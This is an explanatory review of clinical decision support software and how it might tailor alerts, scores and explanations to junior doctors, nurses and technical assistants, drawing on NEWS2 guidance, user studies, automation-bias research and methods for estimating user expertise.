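# Clinical decision support that adapts to junior doctors, nurses and technical assistants

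## What are these systems, and who uses them?

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that uses a patient's data to help staff make decisions, by giving them an alert, a score, a suggestion or an explanation. Hospitals use it to warn a doctor about a drug allergy, flag a patient whose condition is worsening, or mark a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray. Staff make the final decision. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates these systems back to the 1970s, when they were slow, separate from the hospital's other systems and rarely used outside universities. Many now run inside the electronic health record, which staff use to write notes, order tests and prescribe, so staff see the advice as they work.

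US government definitions of a CDSS cover more people than "the clinician" often named in other definitions. *The Basics*, a page on the government's health IT website, lists clinicians, staff and patients as recipients, and *Clinical Decision Support*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), addresses the whole clinical team. That team includes junior doctors, nurses and technical assistants. Junior doctors, also called trainees or residents, have qualified but are still in supervised postgraduate training. Technical assistants acquire or process measurements and images, and include radiographers, sonographers, laboratory technologists and sleep technicians.

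### What the software produces, and for whom

The simplest systems run on IF–THEN rules that people have written in advance. For example, if the record lists a penicillin allergy and someone orders amoxicillin, the system shows a warning. Sutton and colleagues divide such a system into the stored rules, an "inference engine" that applies them to the patient's data, and the screen or message that shows the user the result. The output is a short message about a problem such as a drug the patient should not have, a dose outside the safe range, or an overdue test. It usually goes to whoever is placing the order, most often a doctor, but rules can address nurses too. In one intensive care system that Sutton and colleagues describe, the software prompted nurses to measure blood glucose at intervals that depended on the patient's characteristics and earlier readings.

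This support can either interrupt users or be available for them to consult. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts*, another US government page, classifies rules and alerts as active support. It classifies order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for one condition), patient reports and documentation templates as passive.

Rules can also fail without anyone noticing. Sutton and colleagues describe a program that reminded staff to vaccinate patients whose spleen had been surgically removed. It searched only the problem list in each patient's record, so it missed the many patients whose operation was recorded only elsewhere.

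A risk score combines several measurements into one number. British hospitals use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, from the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors. Staff record breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Each reading scores up to three points, depending on how far it is from normal, and extra oxygen adds two. A nurse can add up the points on paper, or the electronic record can calculate the total. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) treats the score as a clinical decision support system (CDSS) that is useful only if staff can act on it and it adds to what is already obvious at the bedside.

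Staff act on the response that their hospital attaches to each score. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out these responses.

| Score | Minimum monitoring | What the registered nurse does | Who else comes in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Continues routine scoring | Nobody |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | Assesses the patient; decides whether to monitor more often or escalate | Nobody, unless the nurse escalates |
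| 3 on any single measurement | Hourly | Informs the medical team | The team reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | Hourly | Informs the medical team at once and requests urgent assessment | A clinician or team with core skills in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Informs the medical team at once | A doctor of at least specialist registrar level; a team with critical care skills |

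The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) adds that patients should be assessed within 60 minutes of a new score of 5 or 6, and within 30 minutes of a new score of 7 or more. Doctors can also set a different threshold for an individual patient, such as someone with chronic lung failure who scores points for low oxygen every day.

Other scores come from machine learning. A program finds patterns in the records of past patients and uses them to estimate, for example, a new patient's risk of a dangerous infection. Sutton and colleagues point out that because no expert wrote the logic down, staff may be unable to tell why a score is high.

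Image and signal analysis software works from a scan, a heart tracing or a laboratory sample. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists typical functions, including measuring structures, separating normal from abnormal ones, locating a suspected nodule and detecting an irregular heart rhythm. The output may be a box on the image, a category, or a line of text above the tracing. It is meant mainly for the doctor who interprets the scan, but a radiographer or technician is often at the machine when the result appears and may well read it first.

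The newest systems use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes text in reply. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) explains that, unlike rule-based software, such a model can work from free-text notes. In conversation, it can also summarise a case, point out missing or conflicting information and outline possible diagnoses. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, began with rule-based decision trees that gave reminders for some common conditions, but found them too narrow for the variety of its patients. Penda then added a language-model assistant that clinicians could consult by pressing a button. The assistant suggested possible diagnoses, further tests or referrals, and treatments, which the clinician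 could follow or ignore, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026).

Penda's next version ran automatically each time a clinician finished an important field of the record. It returned a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider. Green appeared as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician could open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on.

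Doctors also consult language models on their own initiative. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), general practice trainees in Germany said they use them to look for diagnoses they had not thought of and to get a second opinion. Few of these products are legally medical devices. *Blocking the Reflection* counted only one language-model system for individual clinical decisions, Prof. Valmed, that had this status in the European Union as of January 2026.

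### One patient, three jobs

For example, a 64-year-old woman on a surgical ward might report chest pain two days after a bowel operation. A technician records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A nurse finds a breathing rate of 22, a pulse of 115 and a systolic blood pressure of 105, with everything else normal. These three readings score 2, 2 and 1 on NEWS2, for a total of 5. A junior doctor comes to see her.

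Technicians are trained to take measurements correctly, which includes checking that the electrodes are in the right places, that movement hasn't interfered with the tracing, and that it carries the right patient's name. They may repeat a poor recording without asking anyone. Diagnosing the patient or starting treatment is normally outside their job, and they pass a tracing that looks alarming straight to the nurse or doctor. The limits vary between countries and hospitals; some radiographers, for instance, take further training and write reports on certain images. Healthcare assistants, who often take the routine readings on a ward, work within a similar limit. The NEWS2 chart has a space for them to initial once they have told a registered nurse about an abnormal score, according to OCB Media's answers to users' questions.

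Nurses spend far more time with patients than anyone else does. *Capabilities of computerized decision support systems supporting the nursing process* (Abi Khalil, Saab and colleagues, 2025) describes nursing as a cycle of assessment, nursing diagnosis, planning, intervention and evaluation. If a doctor has diagnosed a stroke, the nursing diagnoses may include impaired speech, a risk of falling, chronic pain and family life disrupted by the illness. Some software supports this cycle directly by proposing nursing diagnoses from the data a nurse enters and linking them to interventions. Most decision support for nurses, however, deals with one problem at a time, such as falls or pressure ulcers.

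The nurse can monitor the woman with chest pain more closely, make her comfortable and call for help. The nurse must call if the score is 5, but the Royal College of Physicians tells staff that any concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review, whatever the score.

The junior doctor is trained in diagnosis and treatment, and has to work out whether the pain comes from the heart, a blood clot in the lung or the operation. The doctor may order blood tests and a scan and prescribe drugs. Some steps, such as a return to the operating theatre, need a senior's agreement. In other cases the junior acts first and a senior checks later, which is common at night. Who is legally responsible for the result is a separate question from who made the decision.

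The senior doctor a junior calls may still be in training. At NNUH, a hospital trust in Norwich, England, the call-out procedure runs from the nurse in charge through the ward co-ordinator to a doctor, and then to "senior doctor review", which means a specialty trainee (a doctor further along in training) or above.

### Profession, experience and authority

Junior doctors, nurses and technical assistants differ in three ways that can point in opposite directions. Ranking them from doctor down to technical assistant combines these differences, so a lower rank does not necessarily mean that a user needs simpler advice.

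Profession determines what a person has learned to judge. Experience is how much they have practised in that profession, especially with the type of patient being treated. Authority is what they may do without asking anyone. A nurse with twenty years on a cardiac ward may recognise a heart attack sooner than a doctor in the first month of work, and may know which drug the patient needs. But the new doctor still has to write the prescription unless the nurse has a prescribing qualification, which some countries offer.

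Profession is not a reliable guide to a clinician's authority to diagnose and treat, either. Most of Penda's users are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year supervised internship. They are not doctors, but they deliver most primary care in Kenya. They diagnose and treat the whole range of illness, so a tool that gave treatment advice only to doctors would not meet their needs.

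Each profession also has ranks. Jones, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, interviewed staff at a hospital in Perth, Australia, about handing over a deteriorating patient. Enrolled nurses, registered nurses and clinical nurses raised concerns, senior nurses or doctors received them, and one participant had done both.

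The NEWS2 thresholds also mix skill and rank. At a score of 5 the responder must have particular skills, and at 7 the doctor must hold a particular rank. Rank is a reasonable but imperfect indicator of skill.

Software that adapts to its user can get only some of the information it needs from the record system. A login usually carries a job title and a set of permissions, so a program can easily tell a nurse from a doctor and a prescriber from a non-prescriber. But a login gives little information about experience. A doctor ten years out of medical school who moved to cardiology last week is a novice there, and the job title will not show it. *Context factors in clinical decision-making* (Schuler, Jung and colleagues, 2025) calls for decision support that brings the right information to the right person at the right time. The review lists a physician's skills and knowledge under the individual,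 with separate headings for colleagues and the institution. Designers could sensibly copy this separation.

### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. Researchers first described it in aviation, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a widely used definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

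Suppose the junior doctor notices that the woman's calf is swollen, suspects a clot and plans a scan, but cancels it after a chest-pain program rates her as low risk. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes this pattern, in which clinicians reverse their own correct decision to follow incorrect advice. This is an error of commission, because the doctor acted on the advice. The FDA guidance also describes errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. For example, a nurse might think a patient looks grey and unwell but not call because the score has stayed at 2.

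Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. For example, a sleep technician reviews an overnight recording and accepts a pause in breathing that the software counted only because the airflow sensor had slipped off. Many authors use over-reliance and automation bias as synonyms, but the two can need different remedies. A technician who has never seen a slipped sensor has no judgement of their own to override, so the remedy is probably teaching. If the technician noticed the loose sensor and still deferred to the software, that would be automation bias, and more teaching about sensors would not help much.

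Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. When Penda's quality team audited its first language-model assistant, the team noted many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct, usable feedback. One well-known cause is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many trivial warnings start to dismiss all warnings, including important ones.

Counting how often staff agree with the software cannot detect over-reliance, under-reliance or automation bias. Someone who agrees every time is relying on it well only if it is always right. To measure over-reliance or under-reliance, a researcher has to know whether the advice was correct in each case. To measure automation bias, the researcher also needs to know what evidence the person had against the advice, or what they would have decided without it.

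## What do different users say they need from the same tool?

Most of what researchers know about different users' needs comes from asking them. The studies are small, often with seven to twenty people, and many took place in intensive care. Technical assistants are almost absent from them. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of hospital staff's views on software that explains its predictions. Its listed participants include doctors, nurses and dietitians but no radiographers or laboratory staff, so it offers little guidance on designing for sonographers.

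### Differences between professions

The clearest differences come from a health centre in Finland where all 48 professional staff (15 physicians, 24 nurses and nine others, including physiotherapists and a psychologist) saw the same kinds of automatic message. Drug interaction alerts, reminders (such as for an overdue blood pressure check) and links to guidelines appeared when someone opened a record, entered a diagnosis or prescribed a drug. *Clinical decision support must be useful, functional is not enough* (Kortteisto, Komulainen and colleagues, 2012) reports on four focus groups held there and a questionnaire that 28 of 45 people returned.

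Five of nine physicians, three of 12 nurses and none of the four other professionals who answered said the guidance supported their work. The preventive-care nurses, the physiotherapists and the psychologist found it unhelpful because it consisted mainly of drug alerts. One nurse who did not prescribe said nearly all the messages were about drug interactions.

Only one person in the whole sample said the software was hard to use. Many nurses answered "cannot say" to many of the questions, which suggests that some had barely used it. A swine flu epidemic took up much of their time during the study, and those answering the phones said they looked up nothing beyond what the patient had called about. The nurses' low ratings therefore reflect their workload as well as the content of the messages.

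Physicians thought the guideline links were too long and not useful, and only the physiotherapists valued them. Removing the links to please the physicians, or on the assumption that everyone except doctors needs less detail, would have taken away the one feature that physiotherapists wanted. The physicians' other complaints were mostly about reminders unrelated to the reason for the visit. One reported skipping the reminders when a patient had 20 of them.

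For *Data Representation Structure to Support Clinical Decision-Making* (2024), Yakob, Laliberté and colleagues asked 11 staff in a children's intensive care unit in Montreal what they wanted from decision support. Staff in every role looked at vital signs, laboratory results and prescriptions more than three times a shift. Beyond that, what they asked for depended on their role.

| Role | Information wanted | Automated help wanted |
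| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior intensive care doctors (5) | A stability index for each patient; guidance on the reasoning behind an assessment; a warning when care departs from guidelines | Diagnosis; weaning patients off ventilators and blood pressure drugs |
| Fellow, a doctor in advanced specialist training (1) | Notice of changes in a patient's condition; a way to separate chronic problems from acute ones | Prescribing; transfusion |
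| Nurse practitioner, a nurse with extended clinical duties (1) | Quick detection of abnormal changes; notifications that are easy to interpret | Prediction of deterioration |
| Nurses (4) | An overview built around the patient's current problem; practice procedures within the tool | Standard prescription changes, such as a new route for a drug |

Two of these rows are based on a single person, so the table gives examples of needs but cannot establish what each profession wants. Five doctors but no nurses stayed on for the meetings at which Yakob and colleagues revised their prototype.

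Profession mattered less in Bristol. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses from intensive care. Participants from both professions asked for short summaries, and two of the doctors wanted to click through to more detail. One doctor was uncomfortable with a system that recommended actions and preferred to see the data and decide. One nurse welcomed alerts as a prompt to think, and another expected colleagues to accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". Seven participants are too few to tell whether such differences come from profession or temperament.

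### Do juniors need more explanation?

Researchers and clinicians often claim that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do, and that the need fades as people get used to a tool. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reach both conclusions. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Three of the 14 had under ten years' experience and seven had more than twenty. Each saw a prototype that warned, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient would trigger the hospital's early warning score, and listed the three factors contributing most to the prediction.

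Little evidence supports the first conclusion. Only two of the 14 said experience affects the need for an explanation, whereas six mentioned the complexity of the patient or the decision. On this point, Rahman and colleagues quote a senior nurse, who called junior staff "the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people".

The juniors quoted asked for other things. A junior nurse wanted the software to sort through information and give a clear direction when she or he was overloaded, and to name sepsis as the likely problem instead of just flagging a temperature. A junior doctor said people actually use the tools that take the least effort. Two juniors are too few to refute the claim that juniors need more explanation, and two of the 14 are too few to establish it, but it is odd that the case for it comes mainly from their seniors.

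The evidence that the need fades is weaker still. None of the 14 interviewees had used an AI decision support tool. Eleven had used simpler systems, such as rule-based scores, and three worked with paper charts. Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person once, about a desktop prototype, and interpreted the answers using an existing theory of how trust in algorithms develops. Their conclusion may well be right, but it is a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and record how often they still opened the explanations.

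The claim also treats clinical experience and familiarity with the tool as the same thing, though a senior doctor can be new to the software. In Montreal, eight of the 11 staff said they knew little about decision support systems, and Yakob and colleagues found that this did not depend on years of practice.

Other studies repeat the belief about juniors without adding much evidence. Van Dort and colleagues cite two studies for the view that these tools particularly help less experienced doctors, one with nine participants and one with four. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 interview-based and similar studies, and in seven of them clinicians believed that juniors would benefit most. Nine studies appear in both reviews, so the two counts partly overlap. These clinicians were also talking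 about the tool as a whole, and a junior might gain a great deal from a well-timed alert but nothing from a paragraph explaining it.

Some senior clinicians seem to want something closer to supervision for less experienced users. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 professionals about patients with several long-term conditions. Five of the 13 experienced prescribers expected to use an AI tool differently from registrars (doctors in specialist training) and allied health professionals. A geriatrician thought an experienced user could bypass steps that a much more junior one should complete. A GP worried that physician associates, who are not doctors but assess patients under a doctor's supervision, might leave out necessary inputs or be unable to judge whether the output was valid. An explanation would help them judge the output only if they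 knew enough to spot errors in the explanation.

In the survey experiment *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, physicians judged written cases with the help of an AI tool. The amount of information they received about the tool made no difference to how they viewed using it, and their earlier exposure to AI did not change this result. This is only indirect evidence against the idea that newcomers need more explanation. General exposure to AI is a poor stand-in for months of using one particular tool, and information about a tool is different from an explanation of its advice on one patient.

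Grades are hard to compare fairly because of who the studies recruited. The Bristol groups had no consultants. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians in Dutch specialist hospitals. The study excluded anyone with less than two years' work experience, which leaves out the newest doctors.

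In the Australian interviews, six participants thought the need for explanation depends on how complex the case is. If so, a tool could offer everyone more detail on difficult cases instead of guessing how experienced each user is.

### What people want explained

Many clinicians, junior and senior, have little interest in how the software works. In two of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, participants wanted to understand the output but did not care about the model behind it. A resident wanted to know which factors and values to look at, and why. Participants in nine studies used explanations to check whether a prediction made sense, and in eight they wanted information they could act on, such as a next step. In two other studies, some participants wanted to understand the model as a whole. One of these studies linked this wish to knowledge of predictive modelling, which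 is distinct from clinical seniority.

The Dutch clinicians asked detailed questions about how developers had built a model, including where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out. They asked in order to decide whether the advice applied to the patient in front of them. One, for example, asked whether a model built using only patients at one stage of cancer would still suit a patient at the next stage. Their questions therefore only appear to contradict the previous point.

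They had less use for the area under the curve, the statistic developers usually report, which measures how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. One clinician objected that a model could score 0.88 and still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand.

Mingels also interviewed eight AI experts, some of whom wanted the software to withhold predictions for patients outside its intended range. Clinicians were divided on this, and one argued that some people in their sixties function like people over 70, so the doctor should decide. Clinicians also disagreed about pop-up warnings, which some expected their colleagues to ignore.

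People also disagree about how the tool should present its output. Van Dort and colleagues recommend showing risk as a whole-number percentage, because participants found decimals and negative values confusing. Parsons and colleagues found that clinicians in several studies struggled to apply percentages to individual patients. An emergency doctor said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis score because it did not help them decide what to do next. Soon after introducing the tool, one hospital replaced its percentages with three risk categories shown by colour or another visual cue, and clinicians found these easier to act on.

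Giving users what they ask for can also mislead them. Participants wanted explanations to list things they could change, and one complained that nobody can do anything about a history of high blood pressure. But Van Dort and colleagues point out that most of these models were not built to identify things users could change. The models find patterns that are associated with a bad outcome, and changing one part of the pattern may not change the outcome. For example, a model might treat frequent blood tests as a sign of danger because worried doctors order more of them. Ordering fewer tests would lower the score without making the patient safer.

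### Why preference is weak evidence about safety

A clinician can like an explanation, understand it and still accept a wrong prediction. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten specialists at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to judge real COVID-19 cases. Five worked in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases. For each patient, software predicted whether the person needed admission or could be treated at home, and the doctors saw three kinds of explanation:

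- SHAP, a widely used method, gives each finding a score for how far it pushed the prediction one way or the other.
- AraucanaXAI builds a small decision tree for the patient, which readers can follow as IF–THEN rules.
- A Bayesian network, which made its own separate prediction, links the findings to the outcome by probabilities.

The doctors rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how much it helped them decide, then chose the most suitable one. SHAP came first overall. The infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of their judgements, while the emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor, thinking aloud while answering, said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors carry in their heads. Doctors with at least ten years' experience split almost evenly, with 48% for SHAP and 44% for the tree.

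These differences are suggestive at best. Bergomi and colleagues compared ratings by specialty and by experience and found significant differences only for the Bayesian network. Pairs of doctors who rated the same cases agreed poorly. All ten doctors were already specialists, so the results cannot show what trainees prefer. Whether users like SHAP may also depend on preparation. The Pavia doctors had watched a training video, whereas in four of the five studies that Van Dort and colleagues examined on this point, participants had trouble with SHAP's charts or values.

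Each doctor saw five correct and five incorrect predictions and knew that some were wrong, yet on average they agreed with 86% of them. Only 50 of the 100 judgements involved correct predictions, so the doctors must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience, the opposite of what one would expect if over-reliance were mainly a problem among novices. The two doctors who had described themselves as sceptical about AI agreed 90% of the time.

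This finding also calls for caution. "Wrong" here means that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those cases may have been borderline. The correct predictions always came first, which may have encouraged trust. The doctors also saw all three explanations before answering, and nobody judged the cases without explanations, so the study cannot show that the explanations caused the agreement. It does show that an explanation can be rated favourably without helping anyone spot an error. The two doctors who thought aloud spent the least time on SHAP, about 17 seconds a case, against more than 30 on the decision tree. They may have been quicker because SHAP is clear or because they looked at it less critically.

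The Australian interviews have a related gap, because every alert in the exercise was accurate. Rahman and colleagues showed participants two methods that sometimes gave different reasons for the same alert, and found that this bothered few of them as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 also said, in some form, that they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. This habit is reasonable for an expert who is usually right, but when a trainee has settled on the wrong diagnosis, an explanation that agrees with it will feel convincing and make the mistake harder to notice.

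People can also misread an explanation without knowing it. In one study that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, a tool scored the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays and displayed vital signs and laboratory results nearby. The physicians wrongly assumed that the score took these measurements into account. Someone who believes this might treat the score as a second opinion on the whole patient, and questions about satisfaction would not reveal the misunderstanding.

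Nurses' reports have the same limitation. In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 13 of 14 nurses described AI tools as supporting their decisions, but the researchers warn that these are perceptions, not evidence of better decisions. Interviews are still a good way to learn that a physiotherapist is getting useless alerts, but researchers have to record what people decide to find out whether an explanation makes anyone safer. Bergomi and colleagues recommend recording decisions before and after each explanation appears.

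## How can one tool vary what it shows to each user?

Designers can vary which content a tool shows, its amount, form and tone, and which next steps the tool offers. Each choice depends on a different fact about the user. Hospitals already hold some of these facts, but others are hard to find out. The example is again the woman with chest pain two days after a bowel operation.

| What varies | Example | What the software needs to know about the user |
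| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | The nurse sees the trend in her readings; the junior doctor also sees her kidney function, which matters before some scans | Profession and current task |
| Amount | A new doctor gets the reasons why surgery raises the risk of a clot; a lung specialist gets one line | Knowledge of this particular problem, and time available |
| Form | Her pulse appears as a sentence, a table or a graph | Skill at reading tables and graphs |
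| Tone | "Call the doctor now", or "Consider a lung scan" | Experience, and fluency in the language |
| Next steps | The nurse can page the doctor; the doctor can order the scan | What the user may lawfully do |

Content and next steps are the easiest to vary, because the software can get the information it needs from the user's login. As at Penda's clinics, what a user is permitted to do is a better guide to next steps than their profession. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) presents screens designed for software that recommends ventilator settings. The software is intended for resident doctors and for intensive care nurses who have authority to change the settings.

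The evidence for varying the amount of information is mostly what people say they want. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in general, experts wanted brief signals that quickly supported or challenged their own view, while less experienced workers wanted fuller reasons they could learn from. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, identifies information density as a main design problem. Its middling usability score doesn't establish its conclusion that one design for all is not enough, because a screen too crowded for everybody would score just as badly, and the remedy would be to remove things for everybody.

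A tool could also vary the format in which it shows data. According to *Optimising data visualisation formats for reporting medication-related care quality indicators*, staff in residential aged care read tables correctly 81% of the time and bar charts 79% of the time. More than half misread funnel and caterpillar plots, which show margins of error as well as results. Using bar charts throughout would be simpler than testing each member of staff and showing the difficult plots only to those who can read them.

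Language models have made tone easy to change, but it is still the hardest to get right. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends that software adjust its vocabulary and conceptual depth to the user's expertise, its language to non-native speakers, and its detail to time pressure. But a model can miss the level it aims at. In *ELI-Why* (2025), participants acting as teachers judged the educational level of explanations that a language model had written for particular levels. Their judgements did not match the intended levels across the whole range. So a tool could estimate a junior doctor's level correctly and still write at the wrong one. Whether matching tone to experience improves decisions is a separate question.

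### How can software find out what a user knows?

Software can easily get a user's job title from the login, but the title gives little information about experience and can mislead designers. The four nurses who reviewed the ventilator screens had each worked in intensive care for at least nine years and had a lot of experience choosing settings, while the four doctors were residents. The nurses wanted less detail than the doctors did. Software that assumed nurses needed more teaching would have added the kind of text these nurses asked to have removed.

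In *Examining Care Planning Efficiency and Clinical Decision Support Adoption*, Yao, Dunn Lopez and colleagues (2023) gave 203 American hospital nurses a 13-question test of graph reading, which takes about ten minutes. They then randomly assigned the nurses to receive the same written recommendations as text alone, with a table, with a graph, or in a format matched to their test score. In the matched group, nurses who scored up to 10 got text, those with 11 got the table, and those with 12 or 13 got the graph. All the nurses updated care plans for two invented patients over three simulated shifts.

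Matching did not help. The matched group took 21.9 minutes on average, against 17.8 for text alone, 20.5 for the table and 22.9 for the graph. The matched group was slower than the text group, but the difference fell just short of the trial's strict threshold for significance. Nurses in all four groups adopted close to 90% of recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, low scorers took about 50% longer with the graph than with text, and high scorers did no better with the graph than without it.

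The test itself may explain part of this. The average score was 11 out of 13, so the cut-offs were one point apart, near the middle of the nurses' scores. With the reliability that Yao and colleagues report (0.70), a nurse's score would typically vary by almost a point by chance, which is enough to change the format. Scores also go out of date, because a new nurse who reads charts every shift may do much better after six months. Few wards would welcome a ten-minute test every few months. A nurse who reads graphs well may still be unable to judge whether the advice is right.

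**Inference from behaviour or dialogue.** A program can also estimate expertise from how someone writes, what they click or how they answer questions. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested the simplest version. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, questions from two exam collections. For each question, the model was run five times to rate the person asking on a scale from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". Agreement between runs was 41 on one collection and 31 on the other, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some more elaborate methods looked more consistent, but one of them achieved this by answering "unknown" for 94% of the questions in one collection.

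A stronger model would probably be more consistent, but it could not extract information that the question doesn't contain. For example, a student who pastes a sentence from a textbook looks like an expert. Cao and Huang's program asks the user an average of 1.2 follow-up questions before it answers, which made its estimates nearly three times as accurate. It learned what to ask from language models simulating users, so it remains untested how well it would work with a busy surgeon at 3 a.m. and whether the surgeon would tolerate the questions.

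*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) estimates a user's knowledge from typing rhythm as well as wording. Forty students typed 1,270 questions about chemistry, computing and business, and rated their own knowledge each time on a five-point scale. The program saw ten rated questions from a student and then estimated the level of the others. It was wrong by 0.40 points on average, while the best earlier method was wrong by 1.16. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because just over half the ratings were "novice", and by the study's counts a program that always guessed "novice" would have been wrong by only 0.95. Most of the improvement came from the wording and the student's own rated questions, since the program without typing data was wrong by 0.49.

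Self-rating is a weak measure of a user's knowledge in a hospital. If a trainee overrates their knowledge, the program would overrate it too, and that trainee most needs to see the reasons. Typing speed would also be a doubtful signal on a shared ward computer, where someone may be slow because they are tired or on the phone.

Tools that estimate a user's expertise may overestimate it more often than they underestimate it. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Copilot replied at a higher level of expertise than the user's messages indicated in 57.4% of them, and at a lower level in 4.23%. These figures rely on expertise labels attached to the conversations, not on tests of the users. If clinical tools have the same tendency, juniors will get explanations that are too difficult far more often than seniors will get ones that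 are too simple.

### A model of an explainer that learns about its listener

An explanation can fail because the listener lacks one fact or one step of reasoning, and a general estimate such as "intermediate" doesn't identify which. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman was asked why magnets repel each other. He replied that a proper answer depended on what the interviewer already knew, and that any answer could lead to further questions. The framework lists knowledge of the listener and interaction with the listener as separate features of an explaining system; for example, a program could store a nurse's profile without letting her ask questions.

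*Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) combines the two features in a logical model. An explanation in this model is a tree with the claim at the root, facts at the ends of the branches, and steps of reasoning in between. A listener understands the explanation only if they can justify every fact and every step.

Suppose the claim is that the woman with chest pain may have a clot in her lung. The explanation might use two facts, that she had an operation two days ago and that her pulse is 115, and one step, that a fast pulse soon after surgery makes a clot more likely. The listener marks each part as understood or not, and the explainer then draws conclusions:

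- If a nurse accepts both facts but not the conclusion, she must be missing the step. The explainer can break it into smaller ones: lying still after surgery slows the blood in the legs, slow blood can clot, and a clot that travels to the lung can make the heart beat faster.
- If she didn't know about the pulse and also rejects the conclusion, the explainer can't tell whether she would have followed the step. It learns only that she lacks the fact, and it leaves its beliefs about the step unchanged.

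The explainer starts with a set of possibilities about what the listener knows and, after each answer, removes those that conflict with it. It then discards any explanation containing a part that the listener can't justify under any remaining possibility. From the rest, it chooses the explanation with the fewest doubtful parts, meaning those the listener can justify under only some possibilities, and breaks ties by choosing the one with fewer steps. An explanation with four steps and one doubtful part therefore beats one with two steps and two doubtful parts. The explainer can also abandon a line of reasoning and argue for the original claim another way.

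Luo and colleagues prove that this conversation ends with the listener able to justify the claim, provided the explainer has at least one explanation the listener could understand. The proof gives no useful limit on how long that takes, which matters on a ward. It also assumes truthful feedback. If a junior doctor who hasn't understood clicks "understood" out of embarrassment or to get rid of a message, the explainer removes the true possibility from its set, and later answers can't bring it back.

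A bigger gap for medicine is that in the model's logic, whatever an agent believes is true, so false alarms can't occur. Real software sometimes flags a clot that isn't there. A program that kept giving new justifications for its claim until the user accepted it would then be very good at persuading a trainee to make a mistake.

### A bedside system for floor nurses, rapid-response nurses and physicians

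A system built for a 350-bed hospital in Texas relied on users' roles rather than estimates of their skill. In *Evaluation of User Interface and Workflow Design*, Yuan, Finley and colleagues (2013) wanted to help staff act sooner when a patient suddenly got worse. They identified three groups of users. Floor nurses usually notice the change first. Rapid-response nurses are more experienced, come when a ward calls for help, and may carry out certain standing orders without asking a doctor. Physicians are often elsewhere and hear about the patient by phone.

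The floor nurse enters a badge number and the room on a tablet and chooses what has changed, such as chest pain. The right side of the screen then lists things to check, most important first, and the nurse answers yes or no to each. The left side lists possible causes in order of probability. Each answer changes the probabilities and reorders the remaining checks. The nurse can go through the list in any order and undo an answer, which suits a job full of interruptions better than a fixed flow chart would.

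Yuan and colleagues did not allow the tablet to show floor nurses material that needs a doctor's training to understand, or instructions to order laboratory tests, write prescriptions or perform advanced examinations. Once one cause became likely, the tablet listed actions for that cause, including what to tell the physician and which orders to expect, so that the nurse could prepare while waiting for the call to connect.

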